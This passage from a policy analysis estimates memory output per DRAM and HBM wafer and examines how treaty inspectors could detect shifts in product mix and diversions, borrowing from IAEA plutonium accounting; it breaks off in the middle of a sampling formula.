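Samsung's 1c node gives about 70 per cent more bits per wafer than its 1a node at the same yield, according to Patel and colleagues. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month on 1a and gets 1.75 terabytes from each makes 175,000 terabytes a month. Converting it fully to 1c would raise that to about 297,000 terabytes with the same number of wafers, which is equivalent to adding 70,000 wafers a month on 1a.

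The gain is delayed because a new process usually starts with a low yield. Chen's article on Samsung's 1c node put the yield at 60 per cent. With a mature 1a line yielding 87 per cent, the newer node's advantage would fall from 70 per cent to about 17 per cent. Below a yield of roughly 51 per cent, it would produce less memory per wafer than the older node. Chen also reported that Samsung had enlarged its 1c die, so inspectors can't infer the number of dies per wafer from the node alone.

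Nodes of the same generation also differ between companies. Wang and colleagues project that CXMT will have about 17 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity at the end of 2027 but ship only 12 per cent of that year's bits. CXMT would therefore get about two-thirds as many bits from each wafer of capacity as its competitors do on average. The true gap on similar products could be smaller, because year-end capacity overstates what a growing company had available during the year. It could also be larger, because the competitors put far more of their wafers into HBM, which lowers their average bits per wafer.

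Inspectors would therefore need a conversion figure for each maker and node, but they wouldn't have to revise these figures constantly. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density has only doubled over the past decade, whereas it once grew about a hundredfold per decade.

### Why HBM uses more silicon

Raghu Sreeramaneni, who designs HBM at Micron, told the Hot Chips engineering conference in August 2026 that HBM takes about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity. Asked whether newer products were narrowing the gap, he said it was "definitely not getting better".

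The main reason is how HBM reaches its speed. Engineers divide a DRAM die into banks, blocks of cells that can work at the same time. Tom's Hardware reports that an HBM4 die has 256 banks, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die. The extra banks need more wiring for data and power, and the TSVs also take up space, so a smaller share of the silicon stores bits. Each generation also has faster connections and more layers, which make the dies even larger. Sreeramaneni said Micron could close the gap only by giving up performance, which it won't do.

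Other estimates are close to Micron's. TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) also gives a ratio of three, though it may be repeating the industry's figure. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a comparable wafer of HBM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) provides a better check because it estimates HBM's share of both wafers and bits. If HBM takes 22 per cent of wafers and supplies 9 per cent of bits, the other 78 per cent of wafers supply 91 per cent of bits. An average wafer of ordinary DRAM then holds about 2.9 times as many bits as a wafer of HBM.

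| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

The rise after 2025 weakly supports Micron's claim that the gap is growing. TrendForce rounds its shares to whole percentages, so the 2026 ratio could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.1 from rounding alone. The calculation also compares HBM with all other DRAM, including chips made on older nodes, while Micron compares it with DDR5.

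It is unclear how much of Micron's ratio comes from yield. Tom's Hardware attributes the ratio to die area, but TrendForce's figures count bits supplied, so they should already exclude dies and stacks that fail. Inspectors who divided an ordinary wafer's output by three and then subtracted HBM's stacking losses could count those losses twice.

For a treaty that counts total output, this ratio matters more than any other number in the conversion. Wafer starts can rise while the supply of bits hardly grows. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) makes this point about 2027. An inspectorate that doesn't know what a fab is making can still set an upper limit on capacity in gigabytes by treating every wafer as ordinary DRAM.

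That limit is a poor guide to speed. Micron's 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack delivers more than 2.8 terabytes per second, or about 78 gigabytes per second for each gigabyte it holds. Tom's Hardware puts a DDR5 die at about 8 gigabytes per second. If that die holds 2 gigabytes, it delivers about 4 gigabytes per second for each gigabyte, roughly a nineteenth of the HBM4 rate. So although a wafer of HBM holds only a third as much memory as a wafer of DDR5, it offers six or seven times the bandwidth. A government that wanted to fit the largest possible models into memory would get more from ordinary DRAM, but HBM would run them faster.

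### Terabytes per wafer, calculated from dies and from shipments

The example wafer of ordinary DRAM holds 1.75 terabytes on the 1a process and would hold about 3 terabytes on 1c. Dividing by three gives 0.6 to 1 terabyte for an HBM wafer. The assumed die size is the weakest part of this estimate, so comparing the result with what companies ship is a useful check.

ZDNet Korea expected SK Hynix to ship about 20 billion gigabits (2.5 million terabytes) of HBM in 2026, up from 12 billion gigabits in 2025. The company could start about 550,000 wafers a month in mid-2026. If 30 per cent of them became HBM, it would use 1.98 million HBM wafers a year and get about 1.3 terabytes from each. The 30 per cent is a guess. SK Hynix has moved furthest towards HBM, so its share is probably above TrendForce's industry figure of 22 per cent, but it could be well above 30. A 40 per cent share would give 0.95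 terabytes per wafer, and a 50 per cent share would give 0.76.

Shipment plans can also change within months. In March, ZDNet Korea wrote that SK Hynix was unlikely to miss its target. By June, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that the company had sharply reduced its planned HBM4 shipments after technical delays and moved capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5. With 18 billion gigabits from the same number of wafers, average output would be about 1.1 terabytes per wafer.

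The Russian technology site Megaobzor, citing Business Times, wrongly gives that figure of 18 billion in gigabytes. 18 billion gigabytes divided among the same wafers would come to 9 terabytes each, three times what an ordinary wafer could hold on the newest node. ZDNet Korea's figures are in gigabits, which gives a believable capacity per wafer. The inspectorate could use the same check to catch errors in a state's declaration.

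Samsung's numbers give a lower result. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand*, cites a forecast from the brokerage KB Securities that Samsung would ship 11.2 billion gigabits (1.4 million terabytes) of HBM in 2026. Its HBM production would grow over the year from 170,000 to 250,000 wafers a month. Dividing the shipments by the annualized production rate gives 0.47 terabytes per wafer at the higher rate and 0.69 at the lower.

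| Method | Main assumption | Terabytes per HBM wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an ordinary die, divided by three | 65 mm² for a 16-gigabit die on 1a | 0.6–1.0 |
| SK Hynix's planned shipments | 30% of its wafers become HBM | 1.1–1.3 |
| Samsung's planned shipments | It starts 170,000–250,000 HBM wafers a month | 0.5–0.7 |

SK Hynix probably has better yields than Samsung, because it has made HBM in large volumes for longer and Samsung is using the new 1c node for its HBM4. But yield alone is unlikely to explain a twofold difference. Samsung shipped only about 4 billion gigabits of HBM in 2025. If it had started 170,000 HBM wafers every month that year, it would have got 0.25 terabytes from each. The wafer figures therefore look more like capacity than production, and Samsung may have left much of that capacity idle or used it for other memory.

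Industry-wide figures support the same conclusion. The four largest makers' projected capacity is 2.05 million wafers a month, and 22 per cent of that is about 450,000 for HBM. If Samsung used 250,000 and SK Hynix 165,000, only about 35,000 would remain for Micron. But Micron overtook Samsung in 2025 to become the second-largest HBM supplier, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

The same industry total gives a rough lower limit on the average memory per HBM wafer. Samsung and SK Hynix together plan to ship 31 billion gigabits of HBM a year, or 0.7 terabytes for each wafer at the industry's rate of 450,000 HBM wafers a month. The real average should be higher, because this calculation includes Micron's wafers but not its output. If those 31 billion gigabits made up the entire 9 per cent of DRAM bits that TrendForce attributes to HBM, ordinary wafers would average about 2 terabytes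 each. That falls between the estimates for 1a and 1c, so the assumed die size is at least reasonable.

An inspectorate with access to the fabs could do much better than this, since it would know how many wafers each company had started. It would still have to match shipments to the wafers they came from. HBM spends months in the fab and then has to be stacked and tested, so much of the memory that ships in one year comes from wafers started the year before.

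### Chinese HBM and unknown yields

Estimates for China show how much the supply of usable memory can depend on yield. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expect this to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. They assume a die yield of 35 per cent for its eight-layer HBM3 and a stacking yield of 70 per cent. The overall yield is therefore about 25 per cent, so about three-quarters of the memory on each wafer never reaches an accelerator.

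These yields are model estimates, which Wang and colleagues infer partly from CXMT's weak profit margins in 2024 and 2025 and from the larger, more demanding dies that HBM needs. If the die yield were 50 per cent, the same wafers would provide 43 per cent more memory. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers would still not know which yield was right.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) directly estimates that Chinese companies will make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips if each chip has eight stacks and 70 per cent of the finished chips work. This calculation is correct only if "dies" means complete stacks, since 7 million divided by eight, times 0.7, is 612,500. If the 7 million were single dies in eight-layer stacks, they would make 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips. Under a treaty that left "die" undefined, estimates of output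 could be wrong by a factor of eight even if no one cheated.

Even if the 7 million refers to stacks, it is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' figures. If CXMT steadily raises its HBM production from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, it will start about 210,000 HBM wafers that year. HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones, so each wafer might hold, say, 600 of them.

| Assumption for 2026 | HBM wafers | Overall yield | Eight-layer stacks |
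|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, 35% die yield | 210,000 | 24.5% | 3.9 million |
| Steady growth, 50% die yield | 210,000 | 35% | 5.5 million |
| 30,000 wafers a month all year, 35% die yield | 360,000 | 24.5% | 6.6 million |

To make 7 million stacks from 210,000 wafers at the lower yield, CXMT would need nearly 1,100 dies per wafer, more than the example's figure for much smaller ordinary dies. AI Frontiers may have assumed more wafers or better yields, or included other Chinese makers, and it describes its estimate as highly uncertain. For planning, 4 million stacks seems a better central figure for CXMT, though it doesn't account for the delay between starting a wafer and finishing a stack.

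If CXMT's HBM3 dies hold 16 gigabits each, an HBM wafer with these yields provides about 0.3 terabytes, a tenth of what Samsung could get from a wafer of ordinary DRAM on a mature 1c line. Monitors who count only wafers would miss this difference.

AI Frontiers also describes a large stock of memory that a count of new wafers would miss. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks from Samsung before American export controls took effect in December 2024. AI Frontiers says this is enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which matches eight stacks per chip with no packaging losses. At the 70 per cent yield it applies to Chinese production, the total would be closer to 1.1 million. Either figure is well above what CXMT's HBM could support in 2026, so the first inventory under a treaty should include finished memory as well as wafers and tools.

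### Which unknowns matter most

The table ranks the unknowns by how much a plausible error in each would change the memory estimate. Memory type and node affect that estimate by changing the number and capacity of the dies, but inspectors would deal with them separately.

| What inspectors don't know | Example | Change in estimated memory | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | Ordinary DRAM or HBM | About threefold | Evidence of what the fab makes |
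| Node | 1a or 1c at equal yield | 70% | Declared starts by node, checked against tool logs |
| Die yield of new HBM | 35% or 50% | 43% | Sampled test records |
| Stacking yield | 70% or 90% | 29% | Count of stacks that pass the final test |
| Die yield of mature ordinary DRAM | 85% or 90% | 6% | Sampled test records |
| Dies per wafer | Die area wrong by 2% | 2% | Measurement of one die |
| Number of wafers | 2,500 missing from 300,000 | 0.8% | Better counters |
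| Gigabits per die | Published capacity | Almost none | Agreed units |

A fab monitoring system would spend most of its effort counting wafers, although the wafer count is already one of the most accurate numbers in the formula. Counting wafers to within 0.1 per cent would do little to improve an estimate of memory that could be wrong by a factor of three. The effort is still worthwhile, because a missing wafer is a sign of possible cheating whatever it contains.

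### Checking yield with samples and test records

To measure yield, inspectors could open a random sample of the fab's wafer maps instead of only counting them. The owner would first send the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of every map, so that nobody could change one after inspectors had chosen it.

Inspectors do not need a large sample. Suppose a wafer's yield typically differs from the average by 10 percentage points. Inspectors could usually estimate the average yield to within 2 percentage points from 100 randomly chosen wafers. If the average yield were 35 per cent, the estimate of usable memory would be uncertain by about 6 per cent instead of 43 per cent. The wafers should come from many production batches, because one faulty tool can damage a whole batch in the same way.

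A map records only the results of the owner's test. An owner could set the limits too strictly, record working dies as failures and keep them. To guard against this, inspectors could choose some rejected dies and watch staff retest them at lower speeds. They could also require the owner to lock all rejects in a cage and destroy them under supervision. For a fab with 100,000 finished wafers a month and a yield of 87 per cent, the rejects would come to about 13 million dies a month, or roughly one and a half tonnes of silicon. Inspectors could also compare the good dies on the maps with the chips that leave the packaging plant.

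Memory companies would object to opening even a sample of their wafer maps. For ordinary DRAM, the inspectorate could usually do without the maps by assuming that every die works. At a true yield of 85 to 90 per cent, this would overstate the amount of memory by only 11 to 18 per cent. For CXMT's HBM, the same assumption would overstate the amount about fourfold. The treaty could make perfect yield the default and let owners lower their estimates by opening their test records.

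## Detecting changes in product mix

Memory type is the largest unknown in converting wafers into gigabytes, and the sample declaration omits it. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month could move tens of thousands of them from phone memory to HBM and still report the same number of starts. Inspectors would have to detect the switch another way, and how hard that is depends on what the fab has to alter to make it.

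### What a fab has to alter

To switch from DDR to LPDDR or GDDR, a fab loads a different set of masks and adjusts some of its recipes. The test lines need different programs and probe cards (the boards of fine needles that touch each die), and the packaging plant needs different packages. If the maker already has a working design on that node, the main delay is production time, and the fab will finish its first wafers of the new type about three months after changing masks. A new design takes far longer, because engineers must draw it, order the masks and correct the faults they find in trial wafers.

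HBM needs nearly 20 more manufacturing steps than ordinary DRAM, according to Tech Times. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, list the equipment: etching, deposition and plating tools for the TSVs, a grinder, and a tool that temporarily bonds the wafer to a carrier wafer for support. The grinder thins the wafer from a standard 775 microns to between 50 and 100, and other tools add tiny metal bumps to both sides. The top die of each stack needs no TSVs and needs bumps on only one side.

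The process node is a weak indicator of product mix. A table in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, by the analyst Hsu (2025), lists SK Hynix's HBM3E and HBM4 on the 1b node, which is also used for ordinary DRAM. Samsung's HBM3E is on 1a and its HBM4 is on 1c. Wafer starts declared by node might therefore show Samsung moving from HBM3E to HBM4, but they would not show the same change at SK Hynix.

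### Why some switches are quick and others slow

A memory maker can move capacity from HBM to DDR5 without converting its specialised HBM tools. The tools that build the memory cells can work on either kind of wafer, and the maker can leave the TSV tools and the bonders, which join dies into stacks, idle. Tech Times describes HBM and standard DRAM capacity as "not interchangeable" because TSV and stacking tools cannot make ordinary memory without extensive re-tooling. That limit doesn't apply to the tools that build the cells, so it is compatible with reports that SK Hynix moved capacity from HBM to DDR5 in the middle of 2026.

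A fab can therefore switch from HBM to another product as soon as it has the masks, but it can switch to HBM only as fast as its TSV and stacking capacity allows. Patel and colleagues note that the industry now states HBM capacity in terms of TSV capacity for this reason. According to TechPowerUp, TrendForce used each company's TSV capacity in 2024 to forecast that HBM would take 35 per cent of wafers on advanced nodes by the end of the year, with LPDDR5 and DDR5 taking the rest. Advanced nodes were about 40 per cent of all DRAM wafers, so HBM would have taken about 14 per cent of the total.

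| Change | What sets the pace | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Between DDR, LPDDR and GDDR, with existing designs | Production time | 3 months |
| HBM to ordinary DRAM | Production time | 3 months |
| Ordinary DRAM to HBM, with idle TSV and stacking tools | Production time, then stacking and testing | More than 3 months |
| Ordinary DRAM to HBM, with new stacking tools in an existing building | Delivery and installation | Up to 7 months before the tools are ready |
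| Ordinary DRAM to HBM, with a new stacking plant | Construction | 19 months before the plant opens |

The three-month figures are estimates based on production time and exclude the weeks or months that customers spend testing a new product. A government making memory for its own use could skip much of that testing.

The two longer times come from current projects. In November 2026, SK Hynix was discussing orders for HBM4 bonding, cutting and inspection tools that it wanted installed by mid-2027, according to ITHome's *消息称 SK 海力士加快设备投资进度，进一步扩大 HBM4 产能*, which relayed a report from the Korean newspaper ETNews. The tools would probably go into unused space at P&T6, a packaging and testing plant in Cheongju. The same month, Samsung broke ground on a packaging plant at Onyang that it plans to open in June 2028, according to *Samsung вложит $34 млрд в производство памяти HBM* (2026). Mass production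 there may not begin until May 2029.

Converting an existing packaging line can be simpler. TweakTown's *SK hynix HBM expansion* reported that SK Hynix converted its M10F line in Icheon from ordinary DRAM to HBM by replacing some equipment and materials and getting permits from the local fire department. This raised the company's HBM capacity from 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month.

A count of TSV tools gives only an upper limit on HBM output. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reported that TrendForce put Micron's HBM capacity at 20,000 wafers a month, half of what many securities firms had predicted, and that the industry blamed Micron's inexperience with TSVs. The gap between tools and output may be wider in China. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of the year, but Wang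 and colleagues later estimated that CXMT was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Either the forecast was too high or many of the tools were idle.

### Dies that can go into several products

DDR, LPDDR and GDDR dies use different signals and voltages, so a maker normally can't sell one as another. But the same DDR die can become a chip with 4, 8 or 16 data lines, and the same LPDDR die can go into a phone, a laptop or an accelerator card. SK Hynix plans to sell more LPDDR5 for AI servers on small removable modules called SOCAMMs, according to its third-quarter results (SK Hynix, 2026). A fab that makes LPDDR for phones could supply these modules without changing a mask.

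HBM stacks can also go into more than one product. Tom's Hardware reports that a new standard called SPHBM4 uses the same DRAM stacks as HBM4 but connects them to the processor through 512 data lines in a standard package. A treaty that defined HBM as memory with at least 1,024 data lines would not cover SPHBM4, but inspectors at the TSV line would still detect its stacks because they are the same as HBM4's.

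Manufacturers also use TSVs outside HBM, to stack DDR5 dies for some high-capacity server modules, so a maker could say that new TSV tools are for server memory. To check this claim, inspectors would have to look at the dies or the finished stacks.

### How makers moved their wafers in 2026

The shift towards HBM was still under way in January, according to Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix warn of squeezed chip supplies for PCs, phones* (2026). This shift raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that some capacity then moved back to making it.

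SK Hynix was the clearest case. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026) cites a June report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that the company was slowing its HBM4 expansion and delaying converting some HBM3E lines to HBM4. Analysts expected operating margins on ordinary DRAM to approach 90 per cent within the year. In July, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were putting additional or flexible capacity into server DDR5 and other conventional memory. They kept making the HBM they had promised to customers, so they could move only part of their capacity.

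The amounts were small compared with total output. TrendForce cut its forecast for SK Hynix's HBM4 shipments in 2026 from 4.5 billion to 4 billion gigabits, a difference of 62,500 terabytes. If each HBM wafer provides one terabyte, this widely reported change involved about 62,500 wafers, roughly 1 per cent of the 6.6 million or so that SK Hynix starts each year. In August, *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share* (Han, 2026) still described the company's focus on HBM as a brake on its ordinary DRAM business.

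By autumn manufacturers were moving towards HBM again. In September, Farooqui (2026) reported in *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM* that Samsung might have another company make some of its DDR5. In late October, 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* that SK Hynix had told investors it had agreed HBM prices and volumes for 2027 and expected the profit gap with ordinary DRAM to narrow. Edaily's *범용 D램에 수익성 밀린 HBM…"내년엔 몸값 두배* (2026) reported that ordinary DRAM was then more profitable than HBM, but that HBM prices might more than double in 2027. SK Hynix's talks about new HBM4 tools followed in November.

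Much of this record comes from trade reports with unnamed sources. SK Hynix reported that server DDR5 drove its DRAM sales in the third quarter, which is consistent with the record, but higher prices could have produced that result without any change in wafers.

The reports also give different reasons for the June change. Chosun Biz attributed it to profit margins. TrendForce's market bulletin attributed it to delays in customer approval of HBM4, and another TrendForce article relayed a report that Nvidia's Rubin processors were late. If industry analysts can't agree on why a public company changed its product mix, inspectors shouldn't expect to infer a government's intentions from a similar change. They should also expect honest makers to change direction more than once a year.

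Long-term contracts may make the mix more predictable. SK Hynix has agreements that cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, and some include deposits from customers. Abandoning such contracts to produce something else would be expensive, and the maker would have to explain why it did so.

### Turning NAND lines into DRAM lines

Converting a NAND line to DRAM raises total DRAM wafer output, while moving wafers between types of DRAM does not. Samsung has been moving NAND capacity to DRAM, and it delayed NAND production at P4, its fourth Pyeongtaek fab, to give DRAM priority. The brokerage KB Securities expected P4 to add around 60,000 DRAM wafers a month by mid-2026, according to Lee. SK Hynix is reserving all its new capacity at Yongin and M15X for DRAM. It plans to increase NAND output by stacking more layers of cells on each wafer instead of starting more wafers.

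NAND makers increase storage capacity mainly by adding layers, which takes a lot of deposition and very deep etching. DRAM makers depend more on lithography to print fine patterns. An owner converting a NAND line to DRAM can keep the cleanroom, the transport system and many of the cleaning, deposition and etching tools, but will probably need more lithography tools and equipment to build the capacitors that store each bit.

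With the exposure counts assumed earlier, 50,000 DRAM starts a month would require about eight immersion tools and three EUV tools. A fab without EUV would need 12 to 16 immersion tools. Some of these tools would already be on site for NAND, but the rest would have to arrive by lorry, and inspectors could compare the deliveries with the toolmakers' records. Records of blank wafer sales would be much less useful, because NAND and DRAM start from the same kind of blank and the site might order no more than before.

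The owner of a new fab can change its planned product mix at any time before the tools arrive, and much of the building would look the same from outside. YMTC, for example, was considering DRAM for its new fab in Wuhan, according to an early report relayed by TrendForce, and has since reserved about half of the building for it. Inspectors should treat the whole cleanroom in such a fab as possible DRAM space until they have seen which tools go into it.

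### A shift that leaves the wafer count unchanged

SK Hynix uses about 30 per cent of its DRAM wafers for HBM, and analysts expect the share to approach 40 per cent by 2027, according to Tech Times. The table applies that change to a fab with 100,000 wafer starts a month, using the earlier estimates of 1.75 terabytes for an ordinary wafer and a third as much for an HBM wafer.

| Per month | HBM at 30% | HBM at 40% | Change |
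|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |
| HBM wafers | 30,000 | 40,000 | +33% |
| Ordinary DRAM wafers | 70,000 | 60,000 | −14% |
| HBM output (terabytes) | 17,500 | 23,300 | +33% |
| Ordinary DRAM output (terabytes) | 122,500 | 105,000 | −14% |
| All memory (terabytes) | 140,000 | 128,300 | −8% |

The extra HBM would amount to about 162,000 36-gigabyte stacks each month, enough for about 20,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. Inspectors who only counted wafers would not detect this increase.

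The 8 per cent fall in total memory is a weak clue because normal changes can be much larger. SK Hynix expected its DRAM shipments to grow by around 25 per cent in the last quarter of 2026. An owner could also offset the fall by moving about 9,500 of the remaining ordinary wafers from 1a to 1c, if 1c provides 70 per cent more memory per wafer. Inspectors would see that move in the declared starts by node and should then ask why total output had not risen.

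A rise in HBM output doesn't prove that wafers have moved, either. *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* (조, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has raised its HBM4 yield to the mid-60s per cent. A maker that improved its yield from 50 to 65 per cent would get 30 per cent more HBM from the same number of wafers, almost as large an increase as the one in the table.

The number of stacks can also change independently. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that some of SK Hynix's customers are switching from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks to build more accelerators from a limited supply. Before stacking losses, 960,000 good dies would make 80,000 12-layer stacks or 120,000 8-layer stacks. According to Hsu's table, an HBM4E die holds 32 gigabits, compared with 24 for HBM4. If the customer also moves from HBM4 to HBM4E, an 8-layer stack therefore has 32 gigabytes, only four fewer than the 12-layer stack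 it replaces.

### Masks and dies

Masks give the earliest sign of a change. Every memory design has its own set of masks, so inspectors could calculate the product mix from the lithography tools' logs within days of a wafer's first exposures. But the fab's owner chooses the name for each set, so a mask listed as phone memory might carry an HBM design. The company that made the mask could confirm the order, but several memory makers make their own masks.

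Inspectors should therefore check the labels by looking at wafers. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix's DDR4 on the 1z node stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and its HBM3 stores 0.16. At those densities, a 16-gigabit die measures about 54 square millimetres as DDR4 and 100 as HBM3, a difference an inspector could measure with a ruler. A wafer holds about 1,220 of these DDR4 dies or 640 of the HBM3 dies.

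Die size may not distinguish HBM from ordinary DRAM if the die's capacity is unknown. A 32-gigabit ordinary die at the same density would measure 108 square millimetres, close to the size of the 16-gigabit HBM die. The layout of the contacts is more reliable. An ordinary die has a few rows of pads for wires or bumps, while an HBM die has dense fields of vias about 40 microns apart, which inspectors could easily see under a microscope once the fab had formed them.

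Random samples would also give an estimate of the product mix. A carrier usually holds wafers of one product, so inspectors should take one wafer from each of many carriers. With 400 carriers, they could usually estimate HBM's share of the fab's wafers to within 5 percentage points. They could probably detect the change in the example by comparing a sample taken before it with one taken after.

Companies would worry about what inspectors might learn from wafers of unreleased designs. A sealed instrument could measure the die and its contacts on these wafers and report only the memory type.

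### TSV and stacking lines as inspection points

All HBM has to go through TSV and stacking lines, and there are far fewer of these than ordinary packaging lines. Samsung's fifth HBM line at Onyang will have about 31,000 square metres of cleanroom. Micron is converting its A3 fab in Taiwan into an advanced packaging line, according to TrendForce. In China, XMC makes HBM wafers for Huawei and SJSemi packages them, according to Patel and colleagues, who described their output in 2025 as research scale. A treaty that covered only memory companies would miss SJSemi.

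Inspectors could monitor bonders much as they would lithography tools. Patel and colleagues say the South Korean firm Hanmi has a near monopoly on the bonders that make current HBM. In April 2025, after the memory maker SK Hynix ordered from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers, which put SK Hynix at risk of being unable to ship its main products within months or even weeks. Hanmi's sales and service records would therefore be a good check on where stacking happens, although several competitors are developing similar tools.

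The number of bonders is a poor measure of output because manufacturers use them differently. Samsung and Micron apply heat and pressure to join each layer in turn. SK Hynix joins the layers of many stacks at once in an oven and fills the gaps in one step, which is much faster. Inspectors would need a separate figure for each method to convert bonder counts into output.

Counting wafers on the TSV line requires a small correction because the top die in each stack has no TSVs. With 12-layer stacks, about one HBM wafer in 12 would not go through the full TSV process, and with 8-layer stacks, one in eight. In a fab with 40,000 HBM wafers a month, the TSV line would process between 35,000 and about 36,700.

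Base dies, the logic dies at the bottom of each stack, provide a simpler count because every stack needs exactly one. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its 4-nanometre logic process. *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026) reports that they took an estimated 50 to 60 per cent of its capacity on that process in August 2026. If a stacking plant receives 100,000 base dies and ships 65,000 good stacks, the other 35,000 dies should be in stock, on the line or among the rejects. An owner hiding HBM4 production would have to hide logic chips as well as memory.

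A maker that moves wafers from HBM to DDR5 may leave TSV tools and bonders idle, and it could later use them to return to HBM without buying new equipment. Seals on the idle machines would give the inspectorate some notice of a switch back, which might take only a few months.

A government could still set up a secret stacking plant. The plant would be easier to hide than a DRAM fab, because it needs no advanced lithography and could fit inside an existing packaging building, as SK Hynix's conversion of M10F suggests. But it would need thousands of memory wafers, which would have to come from a declared fab or a secret one. Counting all DRAM wafers makes it harder to supply such a plant.

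### GDDR and LPDDR meant for accelerators

Most of these signs work only for HBM. Test equipment can help with GDDR, because testers for the newest generation, GDDR7, have to measure very fast signals that use three voltage levels instead of two. LPDDR testers work at lower voltages. Inspectors could therefore tell the types apart, but they could not tell where the memory would end up.

| Sign | HBM | GDDR | LPDDR |
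|---|---|---|---|
| Mask sets in tool logs | Show the type if the labels are true | Same | Same |
| Die size | Useful if inspectors know the capacity | Weak | Weak |
| Layout of contacts | Clear | Shows the type | Shows the type |
| TSV and thinning tools | Strong, except for stacked server memory | No sign | No sign |
| Bonders and base dies | Strong | No sign | No sign |
| Test equipment | Shows the type | Shows the type | Shows the type |
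| Use in accelerators | Very likely | Unclear | Unclear |

A graphics card for games and one for AI can use identical GDDR chips. The problem is greater for LPDDR, because phones use so much of it. Suppose the fab in the example used 10,000 wafers a month for LPDDR, each yielding 1.75 terabytes. A month's output would be enough for about 1.5 million phones with 12 gigabytes each, or about 36,000 of Intel's 480-gigabyte accelerator cards. The masks, tools, dies and tests could be the same in either case, so inspectors would have to follow the chips after they left the fab to find out whether they went into phones or accelerator cards.

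## How small a diversion the count could reveal

The example fab ended its quarter with 2,500 wafers missing out of 300,000 started. Before inspectors can call that a diversion, they need to know how large their counting errors usually are. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem with plutonium for decades, and a DRAM inspectorate could use much of their arithmetic.

### How nuclear inspectors account for plutonium

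The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspections on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for normal manufacturing losses. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms.

Each nuclear plant keeps a balance much like the one for wafers and calls the unexplained difference "material unaccounted for". This difference is rarely zero at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects a standard error (the typical size of a measurement error) of 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

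Inspectors then choose how often they are willing to raise a false alarm. If they accept a 5 per cent chance, they should raise the alarm when the shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard errors. A real loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger to have a 95 per cent chance of crossing that line. This gives a simple formula:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative standard error × throughput

In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller applied the formula to Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which was designed to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that with a 1 per cent error and one stocktake a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. The large Barnwell plant, which the United States had built by the late 1970s, had already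 challenged the agency's detection goals, according to PNNL, a US government laboratory.

Lyman also describes a real discrepancy that lasted for years. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994, probably because powder had collected inside the equipment. The operator could measure this powder only to within about 15 per cent, so inspectors couldn't rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and took more than two years after the problem became public to bring the unexplained amount below 10 kilograms. A DRAM treaty should set a deadline for explaining a gap and say what happens if the owner misses it.

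### Where wafers differ from plutonium

Wafers are much easier to account for than nuclear material in powder form. When a plant handles only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects no unexplained difference between the records and the physical count, and it investigates any that appears. A fab's wafers are also separate items, and many carry their own identity marks.

An owner therefore can't rely on missing wafers being mistaken for measurement error, and would probably have to falsify the records or deceive the inspectors. The IAEA lists tricks such as replacing missing items with dummies and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. A memory company could fill empty carrier slots with old test wafers, or truck carriers from one fab to another the night before a visit. Inspectors could respond by visiting both fabs at once and reading the marks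 on a sample of wafers.

The agency has a formula for the size of such a sample:

items to check = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

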